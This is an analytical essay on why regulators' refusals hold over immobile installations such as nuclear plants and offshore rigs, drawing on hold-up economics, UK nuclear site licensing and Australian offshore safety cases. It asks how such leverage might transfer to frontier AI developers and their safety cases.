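# Regulator leverage over installations that cannot move: nuclear plants, offshore platforms and frontier AI

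## What a safety regulator's refusal is and when it holds

On March 31, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The agency had learned that control-room operators were sleeping on shift. Both reactors had been in commercial service since 1974, and the agency's concern was more with the staff and their managers than with the machinery. The company changed its management and retrained its operators, and the Commission allowed a restart in 1989.

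Regulators can stop a nuclear plant or an offshore oil and gas platform from operating because the law forbids anyone to run one without the regulator's agreement, which the regulator can withdraw. Firms usually comply. Several governments are now considering a similar power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but it is unclear how well it would transfer. Regulators may owe much of their success to the fact that plants and platforms are expensive, fixed in place and easy to find.

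### Permission regimes

A permission regime forbids an activity until a regulator agrees to it. Under the more common arrangement, a firm can act first, and the regulator punishes it afterwards if it breaks a rule. The regulator then has to notice the breach, prove it and collect the fine. A firm that gains G by cutting a corner, and faces a fine F with probability p, comes out ahead on average whenever G exceeds p × F. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, puts the maximum fine for providers of the most advanced AI models at 3% of global annual turnover. A provider that expected a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine would face an expected cost of 0.6% of turnover, which a successful product could easily earn back.

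Under a permission regime, the firm earns nothing from the installation until the regulator is satisfied, so doubt and delay both count against the firm. Suppose an idle plant loses $30 million a month and the regulator wants a $20 million modification. If making the change brings the restart forward by a month, the owner will make it, even if its engineers think it pointless. Leverage here means what a regulator can make a firm accept because refusing would cost the firm more. Real regimes mix permission with penalties. Nuclear regulators also issue fines, but these are rarely what a plant owner fears most.

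Many permission regimes depend on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives set the standard, such as a maximum yearly probability of a fatal accident. The arguments explain why the system meets that standard, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case is valid. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Test results alone are not a safety case, because they come without an argument for why they are enough.

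Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Before safety cases spread, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a firm could follow every rule without examining its own hazards. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people, brought the safety case to British offshore installations. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly believe in them, but critics warn of false assurance because a good one is hard to write and about as hard to review.

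The regulator grants the permission to a licensed operator, the named company that alone may run the installation and is legally responsible for its safety. Contractors may do most of the work and banks may hold most of the debt, but the regulator deals with the operator, which cannot transfer that responsibility by contract.

A regulator can act on that company in four main ways. It can refuse permission at the start. It can grant permission with conditions, such as a limit on power output or a deadline for replacing a part. It can order a running installation to stop while leaving the license in place, as happened at Peach Bottom. And it can withdraw its acceptance of the safety case, so that the operator has to make the case again before it may continue. Refusing permission, ordering a stop and withdrawing acceptance all leave the installation idle, and "refusal" below means any of the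 three. Regulators mostly impose conditions, which operators accept partly because they know the regulator could refuse instead.

### When a refusal holds

A refusal holds if the activity stops, the same firm does not resume it elsewhere, and nobody overturns or bypasses the decision. The refusal at Peach Bottom held because the reactors stayed off, the company did not move the banned operation to another site, and the Commission consented to the restart after the company had dealt with its complaints. A restart does not count as a failure when the regulator lifts its own ban because the operator has met its terms, since the regulator has then got what it wanted.

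A refusal fails if a drilling rig leaves one country's waters after a ban and does the same work in another's, even though the first regulator may record a success. It also fails if a court annuls the ban or a minister sets it aside. Cases where a regulator lifts its ban under political pressure, with its terms unmet, are harder to identify. Somebody has in substance overturned the decision, but on paper the case looks like Peach Bottom. To tell the two apart, one has to compare what the regulator first demanded with what the firm eventually did.

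The tests follow only one firm, so a refusal can count as holding even if a competitor takes up the same activity and the public is no safer. They also do not establish cause. If an owner abandons a plant after a refusal because electricity prices fell, the refusal would still count as having held.

Four features of nuclear plants and platforms could explain why refusals hold there.

- **Sunk capital** is money that a firm has already spent and cannot recover by selling or moving the asset. On one theory of bargaining, an owner with billions in the ground will concede a great deal to keep operating.
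- **A fixed site** keeps the installation inside one state's territory. A mobile unit, meaning a drilling rig or vessel that can work in one country's waters and then another's, has no such tie.
- **A licensed operator** gives the regulator one company to hold responsible, wherever that company's equipment happens to be.
- **Local harm** means that an accident falls mainly on people near the installation, so the government that gives up the benefits of operation also protects its own residents by refusing. The match is imperfect, as the fallout from Chernobyl showed across Europe in 1986.

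A nuclear plant has all four features at once, so a refusal that holds there doesn't show which of them made it hold. Mobile rigs help separate them because a rig is costly and its operator answers to a regulator, but the rig can leave.

### Frontier AI and its safety cases

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading American examples, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well and then until it performs tasks well. The learned numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. A data center is the building that houses the chips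 and includes their power supply and cooling.

A frontier model's weights take up far less space than the facility that trains them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion learned numbers, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. At two bytes a number, its weights come to two terabytes and fit on a portable drive, while the training would occupy a large data center for months. It is therefore unclear what corresponds to a reactor. A regulator could direct a refusal at the developer, the release of a model, a training run or the building, and the four features are distributed among these differently than at a power plant.

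The proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI dates mostly from 2024. Academic researchers, including Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for it, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a research program. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case covers only one system, but it must justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them.

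Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case whose objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. It relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence comes from capability tests and outside experts' attempts to misuse the model. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, after which the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sound, and an inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous systems.

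Proposals for frontier AI safety cases leave the regulator's role open. In the weakest version, developers would file safety cases and the regulator would read them to build expertise, with no power to restrict anything. A stronger regulator would use them to judge whether developers were meeting a legal duty to manage risk, and could make approval a condition of release, as nuclear regulators do. Safety cases could also be used after an incident as evidence of whether a developer had been negligent. The argument for preferring them to fixed rules is that the technology changes quickly, developers know far more than officials do, and there are only a few developers to supervise. But review is slow and depends on judgment, and a regulator without enough expertise may approve a poor case.

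Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think frontier AI has left out the most important part of the safety case it borrowed from older industries. In those industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. The frontier AI versions mostly justify a release after development, on the ground that testers found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one step in showing it is safe. They want developers to identify hazards before training and change the training in response. They also find faults in how safety cases are constructed, such as a published template that puts evidence directly beneath a claim with no argument connecting the two. Buhl and colleagues do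 mention development decisions, including whether to begin a training run, so the criticism about timing applies less to them than to some of the later work.

A regulator's leverage also depends on when it can refuse. A nuclear regulator can refuse at the design stage, during construction, at start-up and at any time in operation. An AI regulator that sees a safety case only at release has one chance to refuse, after the developer has paid for the training and the weights exist.

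### Who can refuse a model before release

Among China, the European Union and the United States, only China has a standing procedure that lets a regulator refuse a model before release, as of early December 2026. The procedure applies to services for the public. The EU requires no prior approval, but *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. No US statute makes release depend on approval, but this year the executive branch has used export controls to halt two released models and has delayed another by asking.

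Scholars dispute how far the Chinese procedure amounts to licensing. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that developers give the internet regulator test accounts before launch, then adjust the model until officials are satisfied. A developer can remain stuck at this stage without ever formally failing. The lawyers expected political content to be the main concern, so this permission regime has a different purpose from a nuclear one. The procedure is still in use, with 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

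In the United States, practice on frontier AI no longer matches the law. The executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review and stated that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. Ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the reasons but disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On June 26, with that ban still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Fable returned a few days later, after officials relaxed the export controls (Fortune, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the advocacy group Center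 for American Progress, argues that companies now effectively need permission. That seems a fair description of these two episodes, though requests and improvised export orders give developers no published standard to meet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three proposals in Congress would put a power to block dangerous models into statute. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release.

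## The view that fixed plants obey because they cannot leave

The simplest explanation for why nuclear plant owners obey a regulator's refusal is that they cannot move the plant. Before construction, a company can choose among countries, and a government that wants the investment has to offer decent terms. Once the plant is built, the company can run it there or not at all. If this explanation is right, the regulator's legal powers matter less than the owner's lack of alternatives, and a firm that could leave would concede much less under the same statute.

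### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated a large Harvard study of multinational companies, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. He called it the obsolescing bargain, because bargaining power passes from the investor to the host government once the investor has built. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain how in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. At the start, the company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers incentives. Once the company has built its mine or drilled its wells, the government can hold them hostage. The government also tends to sour on the deal, especially when the project makes more money than expected and the profits go abroad. Local firms learn the business, so the government needs the company less. The government then asks for higher taxes,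 and in the extreme case it takes the whole investment. Vernon later summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?", according to Eden's review of his work, *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000).

In Vernon's account, the company becomes unable to leave and the host country becomes increasingly able to do without it. A government that seizes a copper mine needs both changes, because it has to run the mine afterwards. A safety regulator needs only the first, because it is prepared to let the plant stand idle.

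The theory fits the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, though it does not explain every outcome. Chile nationalized the mines of two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no Chilean allies and got nothing. Eden and colleagues take the comparison from Theodore Moran's 1973 study, which concluded that companies could make a seizure less likely by making it more damaging to the government. But neither company could move its mine, and both lost control, although Kennecott's allies affected how much Chile paid.

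The evidence for the model is much weaker outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that most scholars of international business had come to think the model obsolete, because studies of factories found that the bargains seldom changed in the host's favor. Factories tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, and a manufacturer with a steady supply of new technology can threaten to withhold the next product. These results mostly support the view that immobility gives governments their power. A study of carmakers in Mexico is harder to reconcile with that view. The Mexican government was strongest when the companies first wanted access to its market, and it became weaker after they had built plants and formed ties with local suppliers and buyers. Those plants were as fixed as a refinery, so a fixed site does not guarantee leverage if the host comes to depend on the firm.

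### Hold-up and quasi-rent

Economists who study contracts between firms call the same problem hold-up. One party makes an investment that is useful mainly to the other, who then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth only $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is what an asset already built earns in its present use above what it could earn in its best other use, here $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

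The publisher may not be able to capture all of that. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down by at most $2,000 before the owner switches customers. With no second publisher, the first could capture the whole $3,000. The owner of a nuclear plant is in this worse position on safety, because no second regulator can permit the same reactor to run on the same site.

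Klein and colleagues also compare a pipeline with an oil tanker. When oil wells and refineries are built along a single pipeline, its owner can exploit them because they have no other way to ship or receive crude at a similar cost. A tanker is just as specialized in carrying oil, but many customers can use it, so its owner has almost no quasi-rent for any one of them to take.

The wells have high asset specificity, which *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) defines as the degree to which an asset loses productive value when it is put to another use or transferred to another user. In Williamson's example from the American railroads, the large rail cars that carry automobile parts cost more than ordinary box cars, but any carmaker can use them, while the racks that hold the parts in place fit only one carmaker's products. The railroads originally owned both, but they ran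 into trouble over the racks and mostly left carmakers to own those. A reactor is more like the rack, while an offshore rig resembles the rail car, because it is useful only for drilling but many countries have waters to drill in. The owner of a very expensive, specialized asset can therefore still be hard to hold up, provided that somebody else wants it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) lists location as a form of specificity, along with specialized equipment and skills learned on the job. Each can turn a contest among many bidders into a relationship between two parties who have trouble replacing each other. Both parties can therefore be exposed, and a country that relies on a plant's electricity also loses when the plant closes.

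Governments sometimes exploit sunk investments. Spiller (2011), in *Transaction Cost Regulation*, recounts how San Francisco raised its payments to a private water company to $5.00 per fire hydrant per month in 1895, in return for bigger pipes and a longer network. From 1898, with the pipes in the ground, the city cut the payment in stages to $1.75. Something similar happened to American nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s, when the state utility commissions that set electricity prices ruled that some construction spending had been imprudent and that customers need not pay for it. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, cite a 1987 estimate of $2–3 billion for these rulings, with the total expected to reach $5–6 billion, or about 6% of what utilities had invested in nuclear plants since 1974. They argue that a utility has little choice but to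 take what the commission offers unless it can move the plant to another jurisdiction.

In these cases about money, a city or a price commission has a motive that a safety regulator lacks. San Francisco kept what it saved by cutting the hydrant payment, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps none of the money a utility spends on new pumps, so it is less tempted to ask for too much. However, a million dollars spent on pumps hurts the owner as much as a million lost on hydrants. The hold-up literature is therefore a better guide to what an owner would concede than to what a safety regulator would ask for.

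### What a refusal costs the firm

A firm's loss from a permanent refusal is the value of operating here, minus the larger of two alternatives: selling the asset for salvage, or operating it elsewhere after paying to move it. In symbols:

L = V − max(S, A − M)

V is what the installation would earn here from now on, after operating costs and any remaining construction costs. S is its salvage value, A is what it would earn elsewhere, and M is the cost of moving it. The firm will accept any demand that costs less than L, so L is the upper limit on the regulator's leverage.

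The following numbers are invented. A nuclear plant costs $5 billion to build and will then earn $6 billion over its life. It has no salvage value and cannot move. A drilling rig can earn $600 million in either of two countries' waters, and moving it between them costs $20 million. The rig would fetch $50 million as scrap.

| Situation (invented figures) | Value of continuing here | Best alternative | Most the firm will concede |
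|---|---|---|---|
| Plant before construction | $6bn − $5bn = $1bn | 0 | $1bn |
| Plant half built | $6bn − $2.5bn = $3.5bn | 0 | $3.5bn |
| Plant just finished | $6bn | 0 | $6bn |
| Plant with two-thirds of its earnings collected | $2bn | 0 | $2bn |
| Rig with equal work abroad | $600m | $600m − $20m = $580m | $20m |
| Rig with no work abroad | $600m | $50m | $550m |

Before construction, the company will abandon the project if the regulator's demands would cost it more than $1 billion. Once the plant is finished, it will accept demands costing up to $6 billion. If the regulator then requires changes costing $5.5 billion, the company will pay, because complying leaves it $4.5 billion worse off than if it had never built, while closing the plant would leave it $5 billion worse off.

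The money already spent does not affect how much the owner would concede. If construction had run over budget and cost $9 billion, the owner would regret the project more but would still concede at most $6 billion. Spiller makes the same point about utilities, which keep operating as long as revenue covers operating costs, even if they will never recover the investment. The regulator's leverage comes from the future earnings that the owner would lose. Sunk capital matters because the owner can save the $5 billion by not building, but cannot get it back after construction.

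Leverage therefore depends on the plant's age and market as well as its price. It rises during construction, peaks when the plant is ready to start, and declines as the remaining earnings shrink. If cheap gas has made an expensive plant barely profitable, the regulator has very little leverage, and the owner may prefer closing the plant to paying for a modest repair. Real owners are in a slightly weaker position than the table implies, because closing a reactor early also means paying to dismantle it sooner.

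How much a ban hurts a rig's owner depends on whether there is work elsewhere. In a boom the owner loses only the cost of the voyage, while in a slump the rig is almost as exposed as a power plant. The length of the ban also matters, because a longer ban puts more pressure on a plant's owner but gives a rig's owner more reason to leave. If the rig in the example earns $10 million a month, its owner will wait out a one-month suspension rather than spend $20 million on a voyage. A six-month suspension makes leaving worthwhile, as the owners of several rigs in the Gulf of Mexico decided after 2010.

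### The people who live near the plant

The argument so far explains why the firm gives in, but the regulator's leverage also depends on the government not relenting. A court or a minister can overturn a refusal, and high stakes make that more likely. If the regulator refuses outright, with no terms the owner could meet, the owner of the finished plant in the example has $6 billion at stake and so has a strong reason to lobby and sue.

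Fixed plants may obey partly because the harm they threaten is local and the same people stay at risk. The people near a reactor live with it for decades, and most of them vote in the country whose regulator licensed it. They can also object in the regulator's proceedings and sue in the country's courts. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards presume that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing to contest its license. The risk from a mobile rig moves with it from coast to coast, so no community has as long to organize against it.

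The research on regulation supports this only indirectly. In Blackman and Zeckhauser's model, consumers choose the regulator and press it to break its promises to investors when electricity bills rise noticeably. Spiller observes that a steel mill has as much sunk capital as a water company, but few voters pay attention to the price of steel, whereas nearly everyone in a city buys water. Both accounts show how voters can make officials tougher on an installation that cannot leave, but in both the voters are motivated by prices rather than fear of an accident.

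The same voters can also oppose a refusal. Closing a plant may raise their bills, and the people nearest to it often work there or have schools that depend on its taxes. The risk of local harm helps a refusal to hold only where worry about an accident outweighs these interests. It is therefore less dependable than the owner's inability to move, which does not vary with public opinion.

### Investors who see hold-up coming

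An obvious objection is that a company won't spend $5 billion on construction if it expects the regulator to take $6 billion afterward. Foresight is central to Klein and colleagues' theory, in which firms that fear hold-up write long contracts, buy the other party, or choose investments that tie them down less. They describe how Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors in the 1920s, refused to build its plants next to the carmaker's assembly lines. General Motors thought this location was necessary for efficiency, but plants there would have been of little use to any other customer. General Motors eventually bought the whole company.

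Investors facing a government have similar options. Spiller expects them to stay away or demand compensation up front. Argentina raised telephone prices far above international levels before it privatized its phone companies, and the companies remained profitable even after the government broke its promise to index those prices. In Eastern Europe and Africa, private phone companies built mobile networks first, partly because mobile networks tie up less capital in one place. Spiller also warns that nervous investors may cut maintenance to a minimum. That would be perverse at a nuclear plant, because an owner who feared the regulator's demands would have a reason to neglect the equipment the regulator cares about.

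The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule limits the safety demands it can make of existing plants. The Commission generally has to show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. The rule has exceptions, including for changes needed to keep protection adequate, so it restricts the Commission's ordinary demands much more than its power to shut down a dangerous reactor.

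The need for future investment also restrains governments. Blackman and Zeckhauser consider it historically the most important reason why regulators kept their promises to utilities. In the 1980s, Canada's National Energy Program sought more public revenue from oil and more Canadian ownership of the industry. Eden and colleagues, citing an earlier study, report that foreign oil companies defeated the program by moving rigs out of the country, canceling new projects and enlisting the US government. The companies' existing wells could not move, and the loss formula applied to the wells alone would have predicted that the companies would submit. They won because they could move other parts of their business and withhold new investment.

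Foresight therefore limits what a regulator can get from an industry over several decades, but it does much less to protect the owner of an existing plant. Even an owner that obtained protection beforehand still has to choose between meeting the regulator's terms and losing the plant's remaining earnings. The regulator also has less reason to hold back in a country that has stopped ordering reactors, because there are fewer future investors to frighten off.

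### Investment treaties

Since Vernon wrote, governments have signed many bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take the host state to international arbitration. The state may then have to pay for what it takes from a finished plant. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* models the relationship between a poor country and a multinational as a severe case of hold-up, and finds that a treaty can solve the problem by preventing the host from changing the terms later.

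Developing countries had long opposed the older international rule of full compensation for seized property, yet these treaties, which give investors more than that rule did, became popular with them. Guzmán, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, argues that each country signs to gain an edge over its rivals for investment, although developing countries as a group end up worse off. His explanation supports the basic premise of the hold-up view, that investors fear being trapped, because countries would otherwise have no reason to bind themselves in this way.

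Host governments have also become more welcoming. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?* (Wint, 2005) cites a United Nations count in which 95% of changes to national investment policies between 1991 and 2002 were liberalizing. But a count of policy changes is weak evidence of how a government treats a particular plant after it is built, and Wint leaves open whether friction has ended in every sector. Eden reports that Vernon, in his last book, published in 1998, judged that the treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them. He worried that Asian countries then opening large utility projects to foreigners would repeat the obsolescing bargain.

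A dispute in Argentina shows how far the treaties reach and how slowly they work. The province of Tucumán granted a private company a water and sewage concession in 1995, then used regulatory rulings, decrees, legislation and a press campaign to force the company's prices down. The concession collapsed after two years. The company and its French parent, Vivendi, took Argentina to arbitration, and the tribunal issued its award in August 2007, a decade after the collapse. The prospect of arbitration had not stopped the province, and Spiller treats the case as a textbook example of a government exploiting a sunk investment.

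Investment treaties constrain safety regulators less than they constrain governments that seize mines or cut prices. Many newer treaties protect ordinary safety regulation. The US model treaty of 2012, for instance, provides that non-discriminatory measures to protect public health and safety are not indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. Tribunals also normally award money rather than order a state to let a plant restart, so a state that loses a case may have to pay while the plant stays shut. The treaties cover only foreign investors, so the Philadelphia Electric Company, an American firm, had no treaty to invoke over Peach Bottom.

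## The view that the license matters more than the location

The hold-up argument depends on the regulator being able to shut the plant. An owner loses the plant's remaining earnings only if a refusal of permission stops the reactor, and a reactor that cannot move would run just as well for an owner who ignored the regulator. A more legal explanation is that owners obey refusals because running the plant without permission is a crime and the state knows which company to prosecute.

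The loss formula can account for this. Suppose the authorities have probability q of stopping an owner who defies a refusal, and probability p of also collecting a fine F. Defiance then costs the owner qL + pF on average, and the owner will comply if the regulator's terms cost less than that. Leaving fines aside, if the authorities had only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the finished plant in the invented example, the most its owner would spend to comply would fall from $6 billion to $600 million. For the rig with equal work abroad, L is only $20 million, so its owner would spend no more than that even if enforcement were certain.

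A fixed site gives the regulator little leverage without a credible law. It is harder to show that a good law would be enough when the installation can move, and the best evidence comes from mobile rigs.

### A British nuclear site license

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* bars anyone from using a site in the United Kingdom to install or operate a nuclear reactor unless a license for that site is in force. Anyone who breaks the ban faces up to two years in prison in England, Wales and Scotland, and up to five in Northern Ireland. The ban covers tenants, contractors and buyers as well as owners.

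The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, can grant a license only to a company or other corporate body. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, adds that this body must be the "controlling mind" of the site. A parent company may provide the money, but the licensed company needs independent authority over the site. It must own the land or hold a long lease. For a power reactor, the lease may have to run for several hundred years to cover decommissioning. The licensed company also needs enough in-house expertise to understand the plant's design and judge contractors' work.

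If an application falls short, ONR explains the problems and gives the applicant a chance to fix them. If that fails, the chief nuclear inspector can refuse the license. A refusal on technical grounds is difficult to overturn because the applicant has no statutory right of appeal, and a judge conducting a judicial review considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The applicant can also ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, or apply again with a better case.

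The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can grant a license long before construction starts, so it controls the later steps through hold points, which the company may pass only with ONR's written consent. ONR typically sets them before the first safety-related concrete is poured, before nuclear fuel arrives and before the reactor starts its first chain reaction. The company therefore needs further permission as its investment grows.

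Once the plant is running, ONR relies mainly on the license's 36 standard conditions, which are set out in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 31 lets ONR order the company to shut down any plant or process on the site, and the company may then restart it only with ONR's consent. Condition 30 may be as useful, because it lets ONR require its consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic maintenance shutdown. An inspector with doubts about a plant can therefore wait for the next planned shutdown and withhold consent, instead of ordering a working reactor to stop. Other conditions let ONR halt construction or a reorganization of the company, and bar an unfit person from supervising safety-related work. Breaking a condition is a crime for both the company and the employee responsible, again with a maximum of two years in prison in Great Britain.

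ONR may also revoke the license at any time, but neither revocation nor surrender of the license ends the company's responsibility for the site. That responsibility normally lasts until ONR gives notice that nothing left there poses a danger from radiation. Until then ONR can issue safety directions to the company, and people harmed by a nuclear accident can bring claims for up to 30 years after it. ONR prefers not to remove a license while this responsibility continues, because directions give it less control than license conditions do. If a fueled reactor is unsafe, it is usually better to order a shutdown under the existing license than to revoke it.

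### Why the license names one company

Under the 1965 Act, the license belongs to the company rather than the plant and cannot be transferred. This stops a company that has lost the regulator's trust from selling the plant to a shell company that would carry on operating it. A buyer has to apply for its own license before it can operate the site, and Condition 3 bars the seller from transferring its ownership or lease without ONR's consent. ONR expects a new operator to keep most of the existing staff at first. It may also ask for a period of shadow working, in which the applicant follows its proposed procedures as if it already held the license. ONR then revokes the old license and issues the new one at the same moment, so that some company is always responsible.

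This rule also weakens the owner's bargaining position. In the loss formula, S is the plant's salvage value, but an owner might hope to sell the plant as a working power station instead. If the license came with the plant, the sale price could approach the full value of operating it, and the owner would lose little from a refusal aimed at its own management. Because a buyer must satisfy the same regulator, it will pay much less for a plant that needs expensive repairs. Non-transferability therefore makes it harder for the owner to avoid the loss by selling, which a fixed site alone would not do.

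A buyer could instead acquire the licensed company's shares, and the same company would still hold the license. ONR requires licensed companies to report any change of 5% or more in their ownership, and it passes the information to the government's energy department. Requiring a report is weaker than requiring approval, but the company must still control the site independently after the takeover, and Condition 36 lets ONR halt any change to the company's structure or resources.

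### Safety cases in Australian waters

Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), names an operator in much the same way. The owner of an installation, or the company with government permission to explore or produce in that area, nominates a candidate. NOPSEMA accepts the candidate only if the candidate will have day-to-day control, and considers whether the candidate can do the job.

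A foreign company must also register in Australia. According to the Minister for Resources' *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), the authorities might otherwise have no legal means of pursuing it for safety breaches. Registration puts the company within reach of Australian courts even when its main asset is a ship, so it replaces part of the leverage that a fixed site provides. If the registration lapses, NOPSEMA must remove the operator from its register, and nobody may work on the installation until it has a registered operator again.

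The current regulations took effect in June 2025. They forbid work on an installation that lacks a registered operator or an accepted safety case, and work that departs from the safety case without NOPSEMA's consent. Work must also stop if a significant new risk appears that the safety case does not cover. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent. For a company, the maximum criminal fine is 500 penalty units and the maximum civil penalty is 5,000, or A$165,000 and A$1.65 million at the rate of A$330 a unit that applied when the rules began. Hiring a deepwater rig can cost several hundred thousand dollars a day, so a fine of this size would not by itself stop a determined oil company. But the regulations also provide for injunctions, and a company that defies a court order risks much more than a fine.

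NOPSEMA normally has 90 days to decide on a new safety case. It must give the operator a reasonable chance to revise a case that it intends to reject, and it can accept one with conditions or for only some stages of the work. The operator must submit a revised case at least every five years. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the earlier case stays in force and the installation can keep operating under it, but the rejection gives NOPSEMA grounds to withdraw its acceptance. NOPSEMA must give at least 30 days' notice of a withdrawal, with reasons, and take into account anything the operator has done to fix the problem. Operations must stop once the withdrawal takes effect. The Minister for Resources expects NOPSEMA to withdraw acceptance only for serious or repeated breaches, or where operations have departed significantly from the safety case.

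For more urgent problems, NOPSEMA can issue a prohibition notice. It issued two on safety or environmental grounds in 2025, according to its *Australia’s Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*. One suspended drilling because the well-control equipment did not meet the standard in the installation's safety case, and the other took degraded equipment out of service.

An operator's duties continue after production ends, as they do at a nuclear site. Companies have to plug their old wells. Three of the five general directions NOPSEMA issued in 2025 concerned restarting decommissioning work. The government has also introduced trailing liability, which lets it make former holders of the rights to a field pay for the cleanup. The change followed the collapse of the company that owned the Northern Endeavour, a floating oil production vessel.

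### Rigs that move and oilfields that do not

A drilling rig comes under these rules when it arrives at a site in Australian waters to do petroleum work. Its operator needs an accepted safety case before the work starts, just as the operator of a fixed platform does, and must notify NOPSEMA when the rig becomes a regulated installation and when it stops being one. Before another company can take over the rig, NOPSEMA must accept that company's own safety case. The rig's owner therefore cannot get around a refusal by handing the rig to a contractor that NOPSEMA has not approved.

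Mobile equipment accounts for a large part of what NOPSEMA regulates. NOPSEMA reports that workers spent 114.6 million hours offshore between 2017 and March 2026, about 31% of them (35.4 million) on mobile facilities. The share varies with the amount of drilling, from 22% in 2023 to 48% in 2024. NOPSEMA accepted more safety cases in 2025 than in 2024, and it attributes the rise to rigs that companies brought to Australia to drill new wells and plug old ones. The rigs' owners had no sunk investment in Australia when they applied, and they submitted to the regulator because they wanted the work. The view that firms obey only when trapped does not explain this well.

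Australia can set terms for offshore drilling because it controls the oilfields. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each coastal state the exclusive right to exploit the oil and gas in its continental shelf, so nobody may drill there without the state's consent. Australia grants that consent as a title, which is a permit, lease or license covering a defined area. An oil company typically holds the title and hires a rig from a drilling contractor. If NOPSEMA, the offshore safety regulator, rejects the rig's safety case, the contractor loses the job and the oil company has no well until the contractor satisfies NOPSEMA or another acceptable rig arrives. The oil company cannot produce that field's oil anywhere else, so it has good reason to press the contractor to comply or to hire a safer one.

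The safety record can also matter to decisions about the title itself, because the government's titles administrator asks NOPSEMA about a company's compliance when it considers renewing, transferring or canceling a title. NOPSEMA completed 508 such requests over the same period, including 88 on renewals of petroleum retention leases and 56 on transfers. The count does not show how often a poor record changed the outcome.

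State control of the oilfield only partly supports the legal view. It shows that a regulator can have leverage over movable equipment, but that leverage comes from a deposit that cannot move, and the law decides who may use the deposit.

### How often the Australian regulator says no

NOPSEMA's data tables show how rarely it uses its strongest powers.

| Safety assessments and enforcement, 2017 to March 2026 | Number |
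|---|---|
| Safety case assessments completed | 825 (123 new, 702 revised) |
| Safety inspections | 802 |
| Improvement notices, which require a fault to be corrected | 86 |
| Prohibition notices | 12 |
| Notices of intent to withdraw acceptance of a safety case | 3 |
| Prosecution briefs | 2 |

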